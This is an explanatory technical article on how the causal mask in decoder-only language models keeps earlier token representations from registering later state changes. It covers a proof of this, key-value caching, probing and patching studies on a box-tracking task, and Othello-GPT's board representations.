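# How causal masking makes language models recompute the changed state of an entity

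## Background: how a decoder reads a text about changing things

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. A rule called the causal mask lets each position in the text use information only from itself and earlier positions. If a story puts a key in one box and moves it to another two sentences later, the network's internal representation of the first sentence cannot take the move into account. The network has to use later positions to work out what the move changed.

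Take this as a running example:

> The key is in Box 1. The coin is in Box 2. Move the key to Box 2. Box 2 contains the

The text stops where the model has to continue. Box 2 now holds both the coin and the key, so either "coin" or "key" is correct. "Key" is more informative, because a model that ignored the third sentence could still answer "coin".

The key, the coin and the boxes are entities, things that a text introduces and can refer back to. Each occurrence of an entity's name or description is a mention, so the key has two mentions here and Box 2 has three. An entity's state is what is true of it at a given point in the text. For example, Box 2 holds the coin after the second sentence and both the coin and the key after the third. The third sentence is a state change, an event that makes an earlier description out of date. Computer programs have the same structure when one line sets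 a variable to 3 and a later line sets it to 5.

### The box task

The example is a small version of a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each scenario starts with a description of what seven boxes contain, with at most three objects in each. The objects come from a list of 100 nouns, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Twelve operations follow, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them from one, or moves them between two. To question the model, Kim and Schuster end the text with "Box n contains", and the model must complete the sentence with exactly the right objects, in any order. They ask about every box before the first operation and after each of the twelve, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

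In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass goes to Box 4, a guitar arrives from Box 2, and other boxes change in between. Box 6 ends up with the guitar and the knife, but no single sentence in the text gives its final contents.

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to avoid two problems with an earlier test by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), which used beakers of coloured liquid. They found that 62.7 percent of the beaker states in question were the same as at the start, so a program that always repeated the initial description would have been right that often. Many of the other answers could be inferred from the word "drain" alone, because a drained beaker is empty whatever it held before. The box task therefore has no operation that empties a box whatever it holds, and Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for boxes whose contents changed. For those boxes, GPT-3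 mostly repeated the initial contents.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* and call its parts the description, the operations and the query. The running example has all three and matches the task, except that the task always names the box an object comes from, and "Move the key to Box 2" doesn't. A reader therefore needs the first sentence to work out that Box 1 is now empty.

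### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If we count each word, numeral and full stop in the running example as one token (real tokenizers differ somewhat), the example has 25 positions. The first "key" is at position 2, the second at position 17, and the final "the" at position 25.

The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Models have from 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The vector at one position and one layer is called a representation or hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream when they think of it as a running total across the layers.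 In the low layers it mostly describes the token itself, and near the top it usually describes the token that should come next. The model uses the top vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A layer has two main parts, attention followed by a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only part of the layer that takes input from other positions. So anything about the key that affects the prediction at position 25 must have reached that position through attention, perhaps by way of other positions.

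### Attention and the causal mask

Attention multiplies each representation by three learned matrices to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. (This "key" is unrelated to the one in the box.) The model computes a score for how much position i should take from position j. This score is the dot product of i's query and j's key, so it is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A function called softmax turns i's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

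In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the computation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided by its square root because they suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. M is the mask. Its entry in row i and column j is 0 if j is at or before i, and minus infinity if j comes after i. For the first four tokens of the running example it looks like this, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that might supply it:

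| | The | key | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **key** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **is** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **in** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The causal mask adds 0 to the scores of the current and earlier positions, which leaves them unchanged. It adds minus infinity to the scores of later positions, which makes their weights exactly zero because softmax exponentiates the scores. Xiao and Zhu (2023) give an example with made-up numbers in *Introduction to Transformers*. The second of their four positions has the scores 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The mask removes the last two, and softmax gives the first two weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Without the mask, the two later positions would get about 59 percent of the total weight. The first position can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

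Real models run several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer; the original transformer had eight per layer. A decoder applies the mask to every head in every layer, so later text cannot change the representations of earlier tokens.

In the running example, position 2 can draw only on "The" and "key". The second mention of the key can draw on the whole first sentence and "Move the", but the destination comes three tokens later. The model could first work out where the key has gone at position 20, the "2" in "Move the key to Box 2", because no earlier position has access to the complete instruction.

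### Why decoders have a mask

Decoders need the mask because they are trained to predict the next token at every position of a text. Without it, the model could look ahead to the token it is supposed to predict, and guessing the next word is easy, as Jurafsky and Martin note, "if you already know it". With the mask, each prediction can use only the tokens up to that position, so one pass over the 25 tokens of the running example yields 24 predictions to learn from, all computed in parallel. Recurrent networks, which dominated the field before the transformer, had to process a text token by token because each hidden state depended on the one before. Vaswani and colleagues give this as a main reason for abandoning them.

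The causal mask has a second benefit after training. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. It doesn't require their queries, because only the newest query enters the formula, as the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier keys and values, so the software can compute those once and keep them in the key-value cache.

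Reusing a stored cache saves a lot of time. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, timed the small open model Qwen3-4B on a laptop chip with a document of 3,774 tokens. Processing the document from scratch took 14.71 seconds, while one further step over a stored cache took 0.296 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time. The cache took up 557 megabytes of memory. In a separate check, all 24 tokens that the model generated from a stored cache matched those it generated from scratch.

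Commercial services also share caches between requests that begin with the same text. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of these caches, explains that such sharing works only if the two texts are identical from the first token. If someone changes the third sentence of the running example to "Move the coin to Box 1", the cache for the first 16 positions can still be reused. If they instead change "key" to "ring" in the first sentence, everything from position 2 onwards must be recomputed, including the sentence about the coin. Exact reuse depends on earlier entries staying the same whatever follows, which also means that the entry for the first mention of the key cannot reflect the move.

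### Encoders, which have no mask

The original transformer was a translation system with two halves. Its encoder processed the source sentence without a causal mask, so every position could attend to every other, and its decoder then produced the translation from left to right. Many later models keep only one half. A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Washington contrasts the bidirectional encoders BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in a randomly hidden word from the words on both sides, with the decoder-only models GPT and Llama, which learn to predict the next word.

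In a bidirectional encoder, the representation of the first "key" can use information from the later "Move the key to Box 2" and may reflect the key's new location. But adding a word to the end can change every representation in the text, so the encoder can't simply reuse the ones it has already computed.

Simply removing the mask from a trained decoder does not work either. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama models in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*. Without the mask, the models did no better than random guessing when classifying short texts after a few worked examples. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the models' weights being unsuited to text on the right, which the models had never been exposed to in training.

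### Probes, patching, and two times to do the work

Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model on such texts comes from two methods. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property off a model's representations. For example, Tang and colleagues trained 100 yes-or-no probes on the representation of the final "the", one for each object in the box task, to tell whether that object was in the box in question. If a probe does well on texts outside its training set, the information is present in the representation, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a transformer that extracts digits from numbers. Their probes could decode the intermediate results of the textbook formula, which made a step-by-step calculation plausible, but they still tested that explanation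 causally.

Activation patching is one such causal test. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as the running example and a copy with "ring" in place of "key". In the first run, the researcher replaces the representation at one position and layer with the corresponding one from the second run. If the model now predicts "ring", the vector carried the object's identity and the model used it. If the prediction doesn't change, the evidence is weaker, since the same information may have reached the last position by another route.

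Researchers have used both methods to find out when a model works out a new state. In eager computation, the model does this as soon as the text reports the change. By the end of "Move the key to Box 2", some representation would already hold the fact that Box 2 contains the coin and the key, and the final position would only have to retrieve it. In lazy computation, the model works out the new state only when a question requires it. The representations of the third sentence would hold little more than the instruction, and the model would have to combine the coin's location with the move at the final "the". The term "lazy" comes from programming, where *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (2015) describes lazy evaluation as a long-standing feature of functional languages. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense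 for software agents that reconstruct the current state from a transcript only when a question requires it.

The causal mask permits either schedule, or a mixture, because both do the work after the change has appeared in the text. An eager model may waste computation on boxes that are never asked about, while a lazy one has to do all its combining in the few positions and layers that remain once the question is clear.

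Eager computation should leave traces that a probe can find before any question arrives. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) looks for these traces in a transformer that follows chains of variable assignments. The probes read the model's vectors at the line breaks, where a model that updated its records line by line would have the latest values ready. At the best layer, they recovered only 30.87 percent of the values of assigned variables. This is evidence against a complete, linearly readable table of variables in any one of those vectors, but a model could still update eagerly and spread the results over several positions.

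## Why an earlier mention cannot register a later change

Information about the move cannot reach the first "key", even indirectly through other positions across the model's many layers. The causal mask blocks later text within a single attention step, and a short proof shows that it also blocks these indirect routes.

Write r(i, k) for the representation at position i after layer k, and xᵢ for the token at position i. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a decoder with two equations:

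r(i, 0) = h₀(xᵢ)

r(i, k) = hₖ(r(1, k−1), …, r(i, k−1))

Here h₀ is the embedding step, including position information, and hₖ is layer k. Because of the mask, the inputs in the second equation stop at position i.

We can prove by induction that r(i, k) depends only on tokens 1 to i at every layer. We show that this holds at the bottom, and that if it holds at one layer, it also holds at the next.

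At layer 0, the representation at position i comes from token i and its position number, and no other token enters.

Now suppose the claim holds at every position of layer k−1. In layer k, position i gets its query from r(i, k−1) and can use keys and values only from positions 1 to i. Later positions add nothing to the weighted sum or to the total that softmax divides by. By assumption, each vector at positions 1 to i depends only on tokens up to its own position, so the output of attention depends only on tokens 1 to i. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so its output at position i depends only on those tokens too. The claim therefore holds at layer k and, by induction, at every layer.

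Two texts with the same first i tokens therefore have the same vectors at positions 1 to i in every layer. The running example could end after its first sentence or continue with the key moving to any box, and the vectors for that first sentence would be the same. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so training cannot change this result.

### A worked example with three tokens

A simplified example compares "The key stays" with "The key moves". A single number represents each token: 0 for "The", 1 for "key", −1 for "stays" and 2 for "moves". The layer consists of just one attention head, in which each token's query, key and value all equal its number.

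The score between two positions is now the product of their numbers. The mask excludes the third word from the calculation for "key", which leaves a score of 1 × 0 = 0 for "The" and 1 × 1 = 1 for "key" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.269 and 0.731, so the output is 0.269 × 0 + 0.731 × 1 = 0.731.

Without the mask, "key" has a third score, which is −1 in "The key stays" and 2 in "The key moves". In the first text, the weights are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so the output is 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575. In the second, they are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so the output is 0.245 + 2 × 0.665 = 1.575. The table gives the outputs at all three positions.

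| Position | Mask, "stays" | Mask, "moves" | No mask, "stays" | No mask, "moves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| key | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 1.575 |
| stays / moves | −0.575 | 1.851 | −0.575 | 1.851 |

With the mask, the two texts differ only in the last row. The mask doesn't change that row, because there are no later positions to hide.

### Why more layers do not help

Suppose the masked outputs go into a second layer of the same kind. At "key", the inputs are 0 and 0.731 in both texts, so the output is 0.461 in both. Even after a hundred such layers, the outputs at "key" would be the same in both texts. Extra layers let information travel further through intermediate positions, but each step leads to the same position or a later one, so information can't reach a position earlier than the one where it started.

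The same goes for models that run one stack of layers several times before they produce a token, because each run counts as more layers in the proof as long as the mask stays on. Written reasoning doesn't change the earlier vectors either. A model can write "the key is now in Box 2" and use that sentence afterwards, but the sentence occupies new positions at the end of the text.

### What the proof assumes

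Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) state in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that a version of this argument requires the tokens up to the position in question, the position numbers and the mask to stay the same.

The first condition applies to tokens rather than letters. If a writer extends "key" to "keyboard", a tokenizer may turn the whole word into one token, which would change the vector at position 2 even though the text still begins with the same letters. If a scheme counted positions from the end of the text, or rescaled the position numbers to fit its total length, early vectors would depend on how much text follows. The mask has to apply to every head in every layer, because a single unmasked head would let earlier vectors receive information from later text, and the layers above could use it.

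The proof also assumes that no other part of the model compares tokens across the whole text, which isn't true of some models. Many large models divide the feed-forward part of a layer into several networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Usually a token's own vector determines which experts process it. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it, so whether the first "key" gets a particular expert depends on how high later tokens score for that expert. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, point out that a model trained this way comes to rely on future tokens that it won't have when it generates text.

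The leak can be large. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) considers a model with nine such layers, in which each token goes to two of 16 experts on average. In theory, the pattern of choices could carry more than 50 bits per token, about enough to identify three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. In a training run the paper reports, experts chose among groups of 512 tokens, and the model's prediction error fell abnormally fast. Shuffling the tokens removed the drop, which suggests that the model was using the leaked information.

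A smaller complication is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation from a key-value cache with generation that recomputed everything, using 16-bit numbers and three open models. On a set of maths problems, the texts from the two methods always diverged at some point. Zhang's test, in which all the tokens matched, was only 24 tokens long, while these answers could run to 128. With 32-bit numbers, the two methods chose the same tokens, so the differences came from rounding and not from any backward flow of information.

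The result is dependable enough that it can be used to infer what kind of model a company is running. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent commercial services prompts of 5,000 random letters, followed by prompts that shared the first 95 percent and then differed. A faster reply to the second prompt indicated that the service had reused its cache despite the new ending, which is possible only with a decoder. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns texts into vectors, showed this speed-up. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, but Gu and colleagues took the speed-up as evidence that it is a decoder.

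### How much a representation contains

The result can also be put in terms of information. Let X be the tokens up to position i, Y the tokens after it, and R the representation at position i in any layer. Then

I(R; Y | X) = 0

The left side, the conditional mutual information, measures in bits how much R would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X. It is zero because X completely determines R. A person who has read "The key" learns nothing more about the rest of the story from the model's vector at position 2.

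The condition "given X" is essential. Text is partly predictable, so a vector computed from the beginning usually carries information about the continuation, but no more than the beginning itself does: I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

In principle, the final vector at a token preserves all the text up to that token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a decoder with random initial weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final vector at their last token is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no such collisions. Because of the mask, the vector at position i is the same as if the text ended there, so the result applies to every position. The final vector at the first "key" is thus a complete record of "The key", though a simple probe may not be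 able to read it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested how well such records can be read back. They worked from left to right through the final vectors of GPT-2, searching at each position for a token that would reproduce the vector there. Their widest search recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. When the search produced a wrong token, the vectors at that position and all later ones no longer matched, but the earlier ones still did. A change in a story likewise leaves the vectors at earlier positions as they were.

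In the running example, each piece of information has a first position that can hold it:

| Information | First position that can hold it |
|---|---|
| The text mentions a key | 2, "key" |
| The key is in Box 1 | 6, "1" |
| The coin is in Box 2 | 13, "2" |
| Something happens to the key | 17, "key" |
| The key is now in Box 2 | 20, "2" |
| The last sentence is about Box 2 | 23, "2" |

The vector at position 2 cannot encode even the key's first location, because the text has not yet given it. It would be the same if the sentence went on "is in Box 7" or "is made of brass". The model can first record the location at position 6. This will become an outdated record, a representation that still reflects the state before a change. If the text had opened with "Box 1 contains the key" instead, the vector at "key" could have held that record.

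### Anticipating a change

A representation can reflect a change that is likely to come. Suppose the key later moves in 90 percent of the training texts that begin like the running example. The vector at position 2 may then encode that keys in such stories tend to move. But the vector is the same in the other 10 percent, so it can't encode whether the key actually moved.

Evidence that models prepare for text several tokens ahead depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict coming tokens from a model's vectors. In general text, their probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The probes did much better with rhyming couplets, where the end of the first line restricts the end of the second. In the largest models, the vector at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme.

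Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this shifted up to 63 percent of completions to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the vector at the rhyme word did shift completions to the new rhyme. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but still drew on the original word when generating the rhyme.

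Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future token isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would say the model is planning. For planning, they require an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", which suits "accountant". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. On couplets, however, even the larger Qwen-3 models they studied seldom planned far ahead.

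*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar finding using a different method. It measured how much information a model's processing of a prompt carried about the tokens the model later generated. On text from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems it extended much further.

In all these experiments, the model writes the future text itself. If it has selected "accountant" in advance, it can make that prediction correct by writing the word. It cannot control a sentence that a user writes, such as "Move the key to Box 2". It can only predict that sentence, and in the box task the opening description contains little information about which object will go where.

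### How training creates preparation

Training signals flow backwards through a text, even though the mask stops information from doing so when the model reads it. If the prediction at position 25 is wrong, training can adjust the weights that produced the vector at position 2, so that in future texts the vectors they produce are more useful to later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, where a position computes only what helps its own prediction and the result happens to be useful to later positions.

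To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", so that no training signal passed from later predictions to earlier representations. Their first task rewarded preparation. Each position receives a random number x, and the correct output is either x itself or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, so the sine of the current number is useless now but may be needed soon. When the sum was required 30 percent of the time, a normally trained model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one 1.03, only slightly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Using probes, they confirmed that the normal model computed each sine in advance.

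Ordinary language gave a much smaller difference. A small GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could not use information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So most of the benefit of earlier text remained even when the model was not trained to compute information early for later use. However, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

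Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. The two results aren't directly comparable because the texts, models and training restrictions differ. Wu and colleagues still let later predictions train the matrices that turn old representations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, and this stricter restriction may explain part of the difference between the gaps.

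They also identified a third source of apparently useless information. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at others where it doesn't help. They studied this in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its representations best captured the squares that mattered for the next move, but the other squares were still partly readable. They attributed this to a combination of pre-caching and shared weights.

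### Old representations as addresses

An early mention can also be useful without containing anything about the new state. Ravulapalli and Chadha analyze a setup in which a model reads a list of entities, each followed by its assigned task, then unrelated text, and then a question about one entity. The vector at an entity's name depends only on the tokens up to that name. If an experimenter replaces the task that follows, the vector stays the same, so it can't encode the new task. It can, however, encode an address, a signal that identifies the entity and that a later position can attach to the task. Other researchers have found such signals, called binding IDs.

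In the running example, the vector at position 2 might mark the key as the first object in the story. Position 6 could copy that mark and store it with "Box 1", and position 20 could store the same mark with "Box 2". The mark remains correct after the move because it identifies the key, not its location. A later position can also give an old record more or less weight in the answer depending on what has happened since, even though the stored vector is fixed.

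Activation patching therefore needs careful interpretation. If replacing the vector at position 2 changes the answer at position 25, the model used that vector, but perhaps only to find the right object, so the vector need not have contained the key's location. Conversely, Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that when a probe fails to find the assigned task at the entity's name, the name may still have a role in retrieving it. They recommend looking for the current value at a later position that has access to it.

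Their argument shows that addresses are possible, but their experiments show little about what form those addresses take. They checked whether models made more mistakes when the vectors of different entities overlapped, as might happen if models easily confused similar addresses. An entity's place in the list predicted mistakes with a score between 0.593 and 0.843, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap improved the score by at most 0.0048. Wrong answers also didn't come especially often from neighbouring entries, so a simple address based on list order doesn't account for the mistakes. The experiments also include no state changes, since each entity keeps the task it was given.

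### What the mask leaves open

The mask prevents the model from registering the key's new location at any position before 20, but it permits both eager and lazy computation. The model could also do something in between, such as waiting until position 23, where the text mentions Box 2 again, or marking the old location as outdated immediately and collecting the contents later. It could also fail to compute the new state at all, as GPT-3 mostly did for changed boxes.

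Training doesn't reward these options equally. After "Move the key to Box 2", the next token is a full stop, and a list of what Box 2 now contains doesn't help to predict it. A model that updates the list there must have learned to do so from the training signal of later questions or through weights shared with other positions. At the final "the", the same computation improves the next prediction. This is some reason to expect small models to compute the contents only at the question, and earlier updates, if they occur, to appear in larger models or in models trained on many texts that depend on them.

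## Whether models update at the change or wait for the question

Suppose the running example also mentioned a ring in Box 3. A model that reads "Move the key to Box 2" could then do one of three things. It could rebuild the full state, so that a vector at the end of the sentence holds the contents of all three boxes. It could rebuild only Boxes 1 and 2, which the move affects, and leave the ring's location in an older record. Or it could wait until a question about a box appears.

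| Schedule | After "Move the key to Box 2" | When the text asks about Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild everything | One vector holds the contents of Boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Read Box 2 from the latest vector |
| Rebuild what changed | One vector holds the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 | Find the latest record of Box 2 |
| Wait | The vector holds the instruction | Combine the coin's location with the move |

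Rebuilding the state of every entity after each change makes any later question easy to answer, but it takes a lot of computation. In the box task, with seven boxes and twelve operations, a model would do 84 computations, each for the contents of one box, to answer a question about a single box. Rebuilding only the boxes that changed would take 12 to 24 computations, because each operation affects one or two boxes. A model that waits for the question computes the contents of one box.

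### Probes on the box task

Tang and colleagues looked for these schedules in two open models, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the opening of the box task so that each object comes before its box, as in "The apple is in Box 0". With the original wording, "Box 0 contains the apple", a model could answer some questions by copying whatever followed the same words earlier.

They trained three sets of probes on the vector at the final "the", separately for each layer. Each set has 100 probes, one for each object that can appear:

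- Global probes choose between eight answers: the object is in one of the seven boxes, or it is absent.
- Local probes decide whether the object is in the box that the question asks about.
- Mention probes decide whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "absent". Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on mentioned objects alone. By this measure, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the vector contains some information about the whole text, but little about which object is in which box. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B.

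The low global score is evidence against a model that carries the full state forward to the last position. The high local score is weaker evidence about timing. The model is about to name the contents of the box, so the vector at "the" must encode them whether the model has just computed them or retrieved them from an earlier record. A model that updates at the change could also store each box's contents at the sentence that last changed them, and never bring the other boxes' contents to the last position.

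To check for such records, Tang and colleagues applied probes at the box number in each operation. Suppose Box 1 contains a peach and the text says "Put the watch into Box 1". The text up to and including the "1" is enough to work out the new contents, so the probes for "peach" and "watch" should be positive there and the other 98 negative.

These probes classified 88 percent of mentioned objects correctly in CodeLlama-13B, but they could achieve that by predicting "no" most of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probes identify, and precision is the share of their "yes" predictions that are correct.

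| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The contents were much easier to read at "the" than at the box number two tokens earlier or at the operation that changed them. This suggests that the models compute the updated contents at the question rather than at the change. Size alone does not seem to make a model update at the change, since precision in the 70-billion-parameter model was almost as low as in the smaller one.

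Still, the vectors at the operations contain some information. A box holds at most three of the 100 objects, so random yes answers would be right at most 3 percent of the time, and the probes did better than that. They may have been detecting the object that the operation names. Tang and colleagues also probed only the last layer at these positions, because the probes at "the" had done best near the top. At a box number, the last layer is mostly used to predict the full stop, so these probes could have missed a record in the middle layers.

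Another set of probes gave a similar result. At the box numbers, they could detect whether the current phrase added or removed an object, but they scored close to chance on the accumulated state of everything mentioned so far.

### Whether the final position replays the changes

A model that waits for the question could still go through the changes in order at the final "the", using successive layers. Tang and colleagues call this hypothesis H3. Under the alternative, H4, the model combines all the changes in parallel.

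Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, gains a watch and then loses the peach. Under H3, probes should find "peach" in the lower layers, "peach and watch" in higher layers, and "watch" alone near the top. Under H4, probes for the older states should be most accurate in the same layers as probes for the final state, but less accurate than those probes. The probes for the older states should do fairly well even if the model never computes those states, because they share objects with the final one.

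Tang and colleagues trained a set of 100 yes-or-no probes for each earlier state. In both models the results matched H4, however many times the box had changed. Older states become readable in earlier layers in small models trained to combine permutations, but they did not in these two models.

They scored these probes only on texts where the model had answered correctly, which excluded many texts because the models often failed. The prompts contained no worked examples, and when the box in question had changed once, CodeLlama-13B gave its exact contents 5.1 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 28.8 percent. Many of CodeLlama's errors came from empty boxes, for which it seldom answered "nothing". Without those questions, it scored 12.6 percent.

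Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's score to 91.3 percent, but the probes did not cover such prompts. Tang and colleagues saw signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama-13B handles removals, so a model that performs the task well might also update the entity's state at a different point.

An experiment on mental arithmetic gives some independent evidence that waiting can be enough. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) blocked input-specific computation in a model's first layers, let information pass between positions in only a few middle layers, and forced all the remaining computation to happen at the last token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of problems. Late computation at one position can therefore solve these problems, though an unrestricted model may also do some of this computation earlier.

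### A new board after every move

Models trained on board games behave differently. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer decoder called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc, and the model learns to predict the next move. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

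In Othello, a move flips every line of opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own, so one token can change many squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a black disc placed on E5 three moves ago may no longer be black. Yet Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the latest move to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probes, small neural networks with two layers, misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with at least 25 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. The probes worked on partial games, so the vector at each move held the state of the board after that move.

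To test whether the model used this board, the researchers altered the vector at the latest move until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They had to do this in a series of layers because otherwise the higher layers would take in unaltered information again. The model's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

This is consistent with the causal mask. The vector at move 5 still describes the board after move 5 when the game has reached move 20, and a new vector at move 20 describes the current board. A full game produces up to 60 such vectors, and only the last describes the current board.

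Othello-GPT has too few layers to make every board in a full game by editing the previous one. A transformer can't build on a finished board in the same layer that produced it. Each edit would need a higher layer than the one before, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, so sixty moves would take about sixty layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. The model does represent what each move changes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the vector at each move also encodes which discs the move turns over. A recurrent network could apply these changes one by one to update the board.

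The model therefore has to compute much of each board directly from the list of moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe could read the board even in a single-layer Othello-GPT. Attention in that model can use only the embeddings of earlier moves, because no position has computed a board yet.

Deeper models can also reuse partial results. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced part of one board after move 8. The vector at move 6 supplied a white disc on D2, the vector at move 7 supplied three black discs, and move 8 itself had flipped a disc on C3. Othello-GPT is thus eager, since it has a full board ready after every move, but it does not compute that board through a chain of sixty updates.

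### What favours each schedule

The two cases differ most clearly in what the model has to predict. After a move in Othello, the next token is another move, and the board determines which moves are legal, so every prediction requires information about the current state. By contrast, the full stop after "Move the key to Box 2" doesn't depend on what the box contains.

Rofin and colleagues found the same effect within Othello-GPT. They measured how strongly, during training, each position's own next prediction pushed the model to represent each square. The push was positive for squares that affect which moves are legal next (95 percent interval 2.85 to 12.38) and indistinguishable from zero for the other squares (−4.69 to 2.74). This helps explain why probes read those other squares less well. The gap widened in higher layers.

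Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on the full board when an easier method will do. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model more and more often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. After that point, filled squares increasingly outnumber empty ones, and each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. The board still influenced predictions late in the game, so the model probably combines several methods.

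If the training objective matters this much, a different one should make models more likely to update an entity's state when it changes instead of waiting for the question. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) takes the most direct approach, training models to output the complete state of a chess game after every move, including castling rights and move counters.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention removes the pressure to summarize past text, because a transformer can always look up earlier tokens again. Their method trains a small second network to predict the transformer's next top-layer vector from its current one and the next token. The second network cannot look up earlier tokens, so the current vector must already contain any information from them that later predictions require. They prove that if both this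 prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, the current vector contains everything from the past text that helps predict the rest.

If a story may end with a question about any box, that would include the contents of every box. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the method requires no change to the transformer's architecture or mask.

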